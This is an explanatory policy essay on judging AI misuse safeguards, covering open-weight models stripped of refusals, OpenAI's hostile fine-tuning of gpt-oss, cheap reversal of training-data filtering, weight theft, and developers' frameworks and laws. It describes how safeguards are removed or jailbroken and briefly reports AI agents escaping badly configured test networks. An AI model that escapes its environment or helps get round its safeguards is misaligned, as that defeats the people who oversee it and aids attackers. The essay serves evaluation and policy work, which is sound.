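The average level of defence is a poor basis for a release decision, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose 900 of 1,000 hospitals can stop 95% of attacks and the other 100 can stop only 20%. A gang that picked a hospital at random would succeed 12.5% of the time, but one that could identify the weak hospitals would succeed 80% of the time. If the 900 strong hospitals improved until they stopped 99% of attacks, the first gang's success rate would fall to 8.9%, but the second gang's would stay at 80%. AI makes this worse if it helps attackers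 scan for weak targets with little effort.

Evaluators who give credit for existing defences can also count the same protection twice. In the uplift calculation from Clymer and colleagues, experts estimate the damage from a successful attack partly from past cases. The victims in those cases had firewalls and backups, so the estimate already reflects those defences. Only defensive improvements since then should lower the estimate, and they must be weighed against any improvement in attackers' methods.

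The developer usually can't check or control these improvements. It can measure how long its classifiers resist a red team, but it can't check the backups of every hospital its customers might attack. Haigh concedes that his advice isn't new. Organisations that have ignored it for years may not follow it in the few months before a release, and some systems can't be patched. The NCSC's plan for a national defence run by AI is at an early stage, and Computer Weekly reports that it will start with government and critical sectors before moving to systems that can serve a wider market. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack in late 2026 left some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions unavailable for days.

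Forecasts of how long defences will last deserve particular suspicion. Zero Energy's designers knew its protections in detail and had tested many models, yet they expected it to last much longer than it did. A software company predicting that thousands of unfamiliar organisations will be ready by its launch date has far less information. Biological defences take longer to put in place, because a new vaccine takes months to develop, manufacture and give to people, while a supplier can distribute a software patch overnight.

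A developer can reasonably give credit for a defence that is already in place at attackers' most likely targets and that someone has tested against a model of similar strength. The developer can also use early access to decide when to release, for example by waiting until suppliers have distributed fixes for the flaws its model found. Promises of future resilience shouldn't make up for weak safeguards now. Any credit should also expire. Haigh tells organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and a developer's assumptions about those organisations can go out of date just as fast.

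## What if the safeguards can be removed?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the hospital gang can run a copy without the classifiers, monitoring or account bans and train away the refusals, just as it could with a stolen model. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a study, led by the university and FAR.AI, of 21 of the most popular open-weight models. The researchers could modify every one to get round its protections. Most attackers wouldn't have to do this work themselves. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", the usual name for a model stripped of its refusals.

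If attackers can remove the safeguards, then *E*(*r*) in the uplift calculation from Clymer and colleagues, the time attackers need to get their requests past the safeguards, falls almost to zero. Attackers become as likely to succeed with the protected model as with the unprotected one. In the worked example, uplift would be about $32 million a year whichever safeguards the developer had built, so nearly all the useful evidence about the model would come from the capability evaluation.

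The loss of safeguards is also permanent in downloaded copies of a model. Mindgard, a security company, spent a week getting Kimi 2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to drop its restrictions, and then alerted Moonshot. CBS News reports that Mindgard had not heard back. A quick fix would have protected Moonshot's own service, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

Evaluators can still lower the risk estimate if the developer left dangerous material out of the training data, if the model is expensive to retrain, or if attackers already have something just as good. The target's own defences also count, as before.

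### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Even a helpful-only test can understate the risk from an open-weight model, because attackers can train their copy to be better at the harmful task. OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical skill, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. That attacker is far better equipped than the hospital gang. The researchers made a version of the larger gpt-oss model that refused almost nothing, then trained it further in biology or hacking.

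On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered model beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. It remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. On OpenAI's biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the others. OpenAI had rated o3, a closed model, below its "High" danger level. On four further tests, run with help from the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average.

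The hacking results barely changed. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools. None of the models completed a cyber range without hints. To solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles, gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts at each one. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but probably not on a live network.

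OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked before release whether attackers could train the model up to High capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods hadn't brought the model to High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level.

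This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because few attackers could train a model as well as OpenAI can. But OpenAI was deciding whether to release its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple tools and incomplete training data. They also compared their specially trained model with rivals' models that had not been trained this way. That makes gpt-oss look more dangerous, so the comparison errs on the side of caution as an estimate of marginal risk.

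Tests designed for open-weight models are still rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family followed all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most followed none.

### Leaving the data out

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Unlike a classifier, this protection stays with every copy of the model. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Halving the data evidently did little, since the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way.

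Stricter filtering of training data can reduce a model's harmful knowledge and make that knowledge harder to restore. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training. The model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to random guessing, while it kept its useful abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that filtered language models could resist up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on about 300 million tokens. AISI, which took part in that work, says filtering can be more than ten times as effective against such retraining as protections added after training.

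A safeguard can still be cheap to remove even if the cost of removing it rises tenfold. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* study would cost less than $100 in computing, if the attacker had suitable data and the skill to use it.

Their own study, co-written by AISI researchers, tested filtering on protein language models. These learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. Scientists use them in biotechnology, but the models could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on a full set of proteins and others on sets with viral proteins removed. They then tested how well each model could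 fill in gaps in a sequence, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which parts of a folded protein touch.

Filtering selectively weakened the models. The researchers scored how closely each model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory measurements, with 1 for perfect agreement. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins by 0.196, but the filtered model's by only 0.071. On other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. But most of the weakening was on a single family of viruses, and scores for several other families hardly changed, so a developer that reported only the average could overstate its protection against the others.

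The researchers then trained the filtered models on the withheld viral sequences, which restored almost all the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. UK AISI described the filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable".

The cost of recovery rose with model size. The 3-billion-parameter model was 20 times larger than the 150-million-parameter model and cost 30 to 80 times as much to restore. If that trend continued, restoring a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested would cost roughly $10,000 to $70,000. This is a long extrapolation from one model design with a single training run per model, but even $70,000 is a small fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

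These figures leave out the work of finding the missing data, which is easy because most of the sequences are public. The tests also measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, not its ability to cause harm. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* separately found that retraining could quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them.

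A developer can therefore claim some credit for filtering against an attacker who lacks the data or the skill to retrain a model, but very little against one who has both. However, Maiwald and colleagues found that the models mostly needed data from a particular family of viruses to become good at tasks involving that family, so restricting access to the most dangerous data could keep filtering effective for longer. Filtering is less promising for hacking, because writing exploits requires much of the same programming knowledge as writing ordinary software.

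### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their joint results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. Those models reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

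On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but it shows that a model intended for public download could attack a small, weakly defended network from inside. A year earlier, the specially trained gpt-oss hadn't completed any of OpenAI's cyber ranges without hints.

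Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the comparison measures the models' ability, not how much help the hospital gang could get from them. The gang might get more help from a weaker model that cooperates than from a stronger one whose safeguards block its requests. The better comparison for estimating the marginal risk of publishing Kimi K3 is with GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. Kimi K3 clearly outperformed it. The institutes ran only a selection of tests, before the weights were due to be released, so their results don't include any capability attackers could add by retraining the model.

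### What are four to seven months worth?

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates how far open models trail by finding the older closed model that each one matches. GLM-5.2 matches a closed model four months older on 70 short hacking tasks and one nearly seven months older on cyber ranges. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Kimi K3 fits the newer estimate. It averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones" in July, close to the 16 that AISI had recorded for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February.

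The estimate rests on a few models, and UK AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be shorter. The estimate also does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Open models can be much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, an attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

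Safeguards on any single closed model do little more than postpone the same crimes by about half a year. But by the time the gang can download the equivalent of today's best model, developers will probably have released a better one, and if they guard that one too, the gang stays four to seven months behind. In the worked example, safeguards that double attackers' time prevent $17 million of damage a year, or about $6 million to $10 million over four to seven months. That benefit starts again with each new guarded model. The real saving would be smaller, because the example assumes that attackers would otherwise have no AI, when they would have the latest open model.

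The delay also gives defenders a head start. Suppose a software supplier needs three months to fix the flaws that a new closed model finds, and hospitals need two more to install the fixes. A seven-month delay would be long enough, but a four-month delay would leave the hospitals exposed for a month.

None of this carries over to biology, and UK AISI warns against assuming that it does. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that open models may trail frontier models by only a short interval there. It is an interview with Steph Guerra, who leads the US research organisation's work on AI and biotechnology. Her team found that the open models it tested had capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. If so, safeguards on closed models do little to keep information from a capable attacker. Guerra stresses that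 information is only one small step towards an attack, so she wants obstacles along the whole path, including DNA order screening and early detection.

Open models also help defenders. When commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack, the company used open-weight models instead. The same month, more than 70 companies signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the arrival of Kimi K3 prompted the letter. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, agreed with much of it but wrote in a company post that broad access seemed at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. The Hugging Face case supports the letter's argument, though investigators could also have got this help from a closed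 model with an approved account.

### Stolen weights

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) uses RAND's five-level scale to compare what four developers said in August 2025 about protecting their weights from theft.

| Developer | What it claimed | Stein-Perlman's view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protection against organised criminals and corporate spies, but not against some insiders | Adequate if true, but the exception is dubious |
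| OpenAI | Risks "sufficiently minimized", with no attackers named | Probably slightly above level 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Level 2 | Credible, but too weak |
| xAI | Protection against a motivated attacker that isn't a state | Very implausible |

Anthropic's exception covered people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Stein-Perlman thinks this could include many employees, and an outsider who hacked one of their accounts might get the same access. He considered level 3 appropriate for the models of the time, mainly to keep criminals from stealing and spreading them. None of the four developers claimed to be able to stop a state, although Anthropic said it planned to. A state's copy could later reach criminals if someone sold it, published it or stored it carelessly. These are one critic's judgements from more than a year ago, and the developers may have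 improved their security since.

A strong safeguard result is not evidence of how hard a model is to steal, because stealing it doesn't involve sending it requests. A model whose safeguards resist experts for seven hours could be stored on a server that a criminal can break into in one hour. To assess the risk of theft, a developer needs separate tests in which people try to get in through its computers, staff and suppliers.

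In the worked example, if there were a 10% chance that criminals had a stolen copy for the whole year, expected uplift under the doubling safeguards would be 0.9 × $15 million + 0.1 × $32 million, or $16.7 million. It would exceed the developer's $20 million limit if that chance were above about 29%. Theft matters most in the first months after a release, because a stolen model loses much of its extra danger once equally capable open models are available.

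### When a rival has already released the same ability

Suppose a rival publishes a model that hacks as well as the one a careful developer keeps behind classifiers. The gang can download the rival's model, so the classifiers may now prevent very little crime while still blocking the hospital's security team. Customers may also leave for less cautious companies. On this view, the developer should judge its safeguards by marginal risk and relax those that no longer achieve anything.

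In August 2025, the safety policies of three of the four developers allowed for weaker safeguards, in clauses that Stein-Perlman quotes. OpenAI could lower its safeguards if it confirmed that a rival had released a highly capable system without comparable protection. It would also have to find that lowering them didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind said that its measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic said that it might lower its requirements because its own contribution to the risk would be small, but that it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

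But every developer can make the same argument about the others. Small marginal risks can add up over a series of releases, so Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival only partly prevents this, because if every company aimed to be slightly safer than the least careful one, they could all end up with weak safeguards.

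Safeguards on a hosted model also let its developer detect misuse and learn from it. In 2026, Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Had those people run an open model on their own machines, its developer would probably have seen nothing. If a company stops monitoring its hosted model because attackers could switch to an open one, it loses the chance to catch attackers who don't switch.

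The argument that a rival has already released an equally capable model is strongest when a developer wants to loosen a classifier that hinders defenders, since it can tighten the classifier again if misuse rises. The argument is much weaker as a reason to publish weights, because nobody can take them back. In either case, the developer should have to show that the rival's model is as capable on the same tests with safeguards off. In July 2026, the American developers could not have shown this for Kimi K3, which scored 32% on ExploitBench while their own models averaged 76%.

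## What do developers' policies and the law require?

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Under most of these frameworks, developers use capability results to decide whether a model needs safeguards, and safeguard results to decide whether those safeguards are good enough. A committee or senior executive judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* adds that developers intend to draw out a model's full ability when they test it, and to halt development if a model gains a dangerous ability before the protections are ready.

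Developers wrote these rules for themselves. Legislators have since begun to build on them, mainly by requiring developers to publish their frameworks and report what they did.

### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each ability it tracks. The table gives the ones for misuse.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help once connected to laboratory equipment |
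| Cyber security | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
| When safeguards must be sufficient | Before release | During development as well |

Staff first use the best tools available to run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers should also train the model further, as they did with gpt-oss. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand to signal that the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has reached High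 or Critical, or ask for a closer study, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory trial.

For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the plausible routes to severe harm, matches each one with safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work, and assesses the remaining risk. OpenAI can argue that malicious users won't be able to get the harmful help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. One of these arguments may be enough for a given route. If OpenAI relies on monitoring, it can accept that the hospital gang will get some answers, as long as it stops the gang before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.

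OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the Safeguards Reports as an addition to the process. OpenAI had previously planned to repeat its capability tests on the protected model to see whether the scores fell, an approach it now calls "flawed". Stein-Perlman points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the protected model would score low even if an easy jailbreak restored its full capabilities.

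After reading both reports, the Safety Advisory Group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards, but it has no veto. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review decisions, but only the board itself can reverse them.

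The biology threshold uses a fixed 2021 baseline, which stops small marginal risks from adding up unnoticed over a series of releases. But when the group judges the safeguards, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. A rival's poorly protected model can therefore make the same safeguards look more adequate, although it can't lower the capability result.

Safeguards could be sufficient under this framework and still fail to stop the hospital gang. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At $5 million per attack, the figure from the earlier uplift example, a gang would need 40,000 successful attacks to cause $200 billion in damage. OpenAI says its wider protections also cover smaller harms. Classifiers that prevent a national emergency will probably stop many ordinary crimes too,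 but the Safety Advisory Group doesn't have to establish that they do.

OpenAI has since applied the rule at more stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate evaluations of models and safeguards during research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This is a sensible response to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before any customer had access to the models involved.

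### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels and uses "early warning" tests to detect when a model is approaching one. When a model reaches one of the misuse thresholds, the company builds safeguards, tests them through red-teaming and other methods, and writes a safety case. It makes the model generally available only after a governance body finds the case adequate.

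Google's threshold for cyber misuse is the point at which a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. This threshold is closer to a statement about risk than OpenAI's is. A cyber range score doesn't show how much harm a model will add, so Google has to make assumptions about attackers and targets before it can say whether the model has crossed the threshold. The threshold addresses what people care about, but two teams with identical test results could disagree about whether the model needs any safeguards.

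Anthropic has moved further from the common rule. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy paired each capability threshold with a standard of protection. For example, once a model might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic had to make a case that its safeguards could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. It also promised to pause development if it couldn't protect a model adequately. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that promise for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors.

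In its place, the company publishes Risk Reports. Each describes what the company's models can do, how people might misuse them and what protections are in place, then assesses the overall risk. This format suits the problem because it covers capability results and safeguards in one argument. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the Risk Reports, a roadmap of planned safety work and a set of recommendations for the whole industry.

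Some of the disagreement about this change is about the purpose of the original promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, describes one goal as making developers work urgently on protections. If a company had declared it unsafe to train a certain kind of model without certain safeguards, it would have a strong reason to build those safeguards. That pressure disappears if everyone expects the company to change the policy when the deadline arrives.

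GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for Anthropic to admit its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. GovAI also fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher, arguing that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility. Both could be right, since Anthropic may be describing its behaviour more honestly than before while giving outsiders less to hold it to.

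GovAI notes that the Risk Reports still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself. However, according to Anthropic's change log, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report since April 2026 and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers can find weak reasoning, as they did in DeepMind's scheming case, but they are much less likely to find a jailbreak that Anthropic's own red team missed unless they can also test the models.

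### What counts as "sufficient"?

None of these policies contains a figure for how well safeguards must work. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google's safety case must be adequate, and Anthropic makes an overall judgement. Stein-Perlman complained in April 2025 that OpenAI's phrase doesn't really commit it to anything, because sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous ability. He wanted to know what level of assurance would be enough. OpenAI's wording could apply equally to a developer that is satisfied when its safeguards resist experts for six hours and to one that wants 600 hours.

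OpenAI's framework requires staff to choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works and to set an "efficacy threshold" for it. The framework suggests several measures, including the resources a red team needs to succeed, the time OpenAI takes to patch a known jailbreak, and the effort a tester needs to open a certain number of accounts without detection. But it gives no threshold for any of them, so outsiders can't tell how high OpenAI set the thresholds or whether it set them before seeing the results.

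The capability thresholds are more specific but also hard to apply. Stein-Perlman points out that OpenAI's High threshold for biology doesn't indicate whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or all of them. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the best estimate was that a model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is "meaningful" help. For cyber attacks, the threshold requires automation. Stein-Perlman worries that models could make human hackers far more dangerous before the models automate anything. If so, the hospital gang might gain a great deal from a model that OpenAI had rated below High.

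He also objected that OpenAI called its capability results a lower bound but left no margin for attackers who get more out of the model. OpenAI has since partly met this objection. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins". It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI hasn't said how wide the margins are, and the Naptime result suggests that their width could matter a great deal.

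Developers have reasons for leaving the standard open. OpenAI presents its list of safeguards as illustrative because many of the techniques need more research. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings unprecedented complexity. A fixed figure could also mislead. If a policy required safeguards to resist experts for ten hours, a developer could hire slower experts, and ten hours of resistance might mean little protection once attackers had better tools.

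These are good reasons not to set one figure for every model in every year, but a developer could still announce a figure for its next release before the tests begin, then change it for the release after that. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives precise figures for the company's monitoring of training and evaluation after the July break-in. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being watched. If developers set a similar deadline for patching jailbreaks, outsiders could check whether they met it.

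OpenAI's April 2025 framework was least complete at Critical, the level where it mattered most. OpenAI hadn't yet decided what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it promised to halt further development of such a model until it had. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had rated Astra Critical for cyber security and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. The announcement also set out what safeguards at that level had to achieve, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated the framework itself. OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the protections, so it didn't simply ignore its promise. But outsiders can put little weight on a standard that a developer publishes together with the finding that its own model has met it.

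OpenAI's leaders want a version of the common rule to cover the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, to make developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability. The levels would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also seems poorly suited to assessing misuse risk, because it doesn't separate skill at writing exploits from skill at writing history essays. The proposal leaves open how the levels would be enforced and what role governments would have.

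### What governments ask for

Official rules and guidance in Europe and the United States vary more in who gets access to a model than in which results they call for.

| Rule or guidance | Capability results | Safeguard results | Who may test the pre-mitigation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | The developer and, with exceptions, qualified outsiders it appoints |
| California's frontier AI law | In summary | In summary | Whoever the developer chooses |
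| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Whoever the developer chooses |
| US voluntary cyber tests | Yes | Not their stated purpose | Government testers, if the developer agrees |
| NIST draft guidance | Yes | Yes | Gives nobody a right of access |

The EU comes closest to the paired reporting that Bowen and colleagues wanted. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce the risks they find. Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused.

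The Code's second draft asked developers to assess risk with and without mitigations. The final text, from July 2025, keeps the comparison but moves it into a Model Report, which signatories normally send to the EU's AI Office before release. The report must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks from the "fully elicited" model, meaning one whose full ability testers have tried to draw out. It must also include the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of the safeguards and their limitations. The samples are useful because an official who reads them may notice refusals or broken tools that a score would not show.

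The Code's signatories must also test their safeguards, including how far someone could bypass or disable them. They must then justify accepting the remaining risk and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains the same commitment, and DeepMind's outside reviewers had asked for something similar. Naming those conditions is valuable because it makes clear to everyone what evidence should lead the company to reconsider. But the Code lets each developer define its own risk tiers and its own criteria for accepting them, so it doesn't settle the argument over what counts as "sufficient".

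The AI Office receives these reports, but the public generally doesn't. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only when outsiders need them to assess or reduce the risks. A researcher comparing two companies' safeguards may therefore learn little from what they publish under the Code, even if both fully comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents and, if they don't establish whether a developer has complied, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Evaluators can be given access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also evaluate models to investigate risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide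 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come from the Act itself, so they apply to Meta as well as to companies that signed the Code.

The Act doesn't mention helpful-only models, but its wording on access seems broad enough to cover them. However, a helpful-only version of a model may not exist, and it isn't obvious that a power to inspect a model includes a power to require the developer to build a new one.

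California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds and assess whether models reach them, apply safeguards, judge whether those safeguards are adequate before release, and use outsiders to check the capability assessments and the safeguards. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much third-party evaluators were involved. The developer still chooses the tests, the pass mark and the evaluators. The law penalises a company for misleading the public about these risks or failing to follow its own framework, so cautious companies have a reason to promise less.

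The state counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The dollar figure is far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm, but OpenAI uses a similar $1 billion figure in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Yet that document's upper two tiers for cyber and biological risk repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, so the law's lower bar for harm has not lowered the level of ability at which OpenAI adds safeguards. Keeping the same thresholds may be reasonable for biology, since a model that helps novices make known weapons could contribute to harm on either scale. It is harder to justify for hacking, where a model that can't automate a whole attack might still help someone do $1 billion of damage.

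California's definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that the hospital gang directed step by step might not count, however much damage it did. That would narrow what a developer must include in its risk assessments considerably, because many attackers will want to stay in control. The EU Code covers large-scale cyberattacks whether or not a person is directing them, so a company that sells in both places has to consider attacks directed by people anyway.

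New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. These reports could reveal a failure of safeguards sooner than any scheduled report, but only after the failure has happened.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the offensive cyber capabilities of leading American models before wide release. President Trump had ordered it on 2 June. As described, the tests cover what a model can do but not how hard its safeguards are to break. The results could give hospitals and software suppliers the early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor want from capability tests. They would be a poor basis for approving or blocking a release, because officials wouldn't know how easily a customer could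 reach the abilities they had measured.

NIST's draft guidance would fill that gap if developers followed it. It advises them to consider testing a model both with and without safeguards, and to judge marginal risk by comparing the model with the tools attackers already have. This baseline is broader than the 2021 one in OpenAI's biology threshold, since today's tools include other AI models. The choice of baseline can reverse a result, because a new model might look dangerous compared with the search engines of 2021 but add very little to an open-weight model that attackers have already downloaded. Developers could report both comparisons with almost no extra work, which would show how much of the danger was new and how much had built up over several releases.

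### Who has a right to test?

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, outsiders test capabilities or safeguards when the company decides a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. In its previous framework, OpenAI had promised audits by qualified, independent third parties. Stein-Perlman says OpenAI ignored that commitment, and describes the new wording as weaker but more honest. California and New York law doesn't give outside evaluators a right to access the model before mitigations are applied. Even the US and British government institutes depend on voluntary agreements for access.

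An evaluator in this position has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. If the evaluator's report delays a profitable launch, the developer might give it less time or fewer tools for the next model, or choose someone else. This can affect the results even if no one acts improperly, because evaluators who find fewer problems may get more work. Researchers without an agreement can attack only the public version of the model, and the developer may ban their accounts for trying.

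The EU Code goes furthest towards solving this. Before release, signatories must have independent outside evaluators assess a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds no one qualified. After release, they must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. But the developer still selects the evaluators and decides who is qualified, so a good test alone doesn't entitle a small research group to access.

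A wider legal right of access would make evaluators more independent, but it would also let more people use helpful-only models. Each extra group of testers adds a place where someone could steal the weights or an agent could escape a badly configured network, as several agents did in the summer of 2026. Developers can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the weights on their own computers and letting approved evaluators connect to them. A regulator could reduce the risk of escape by inspecting test facilities before granting access. It could also assign evaluators to developers so that neither side chooses the other.

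## How were the strongest models of 2026 judged?

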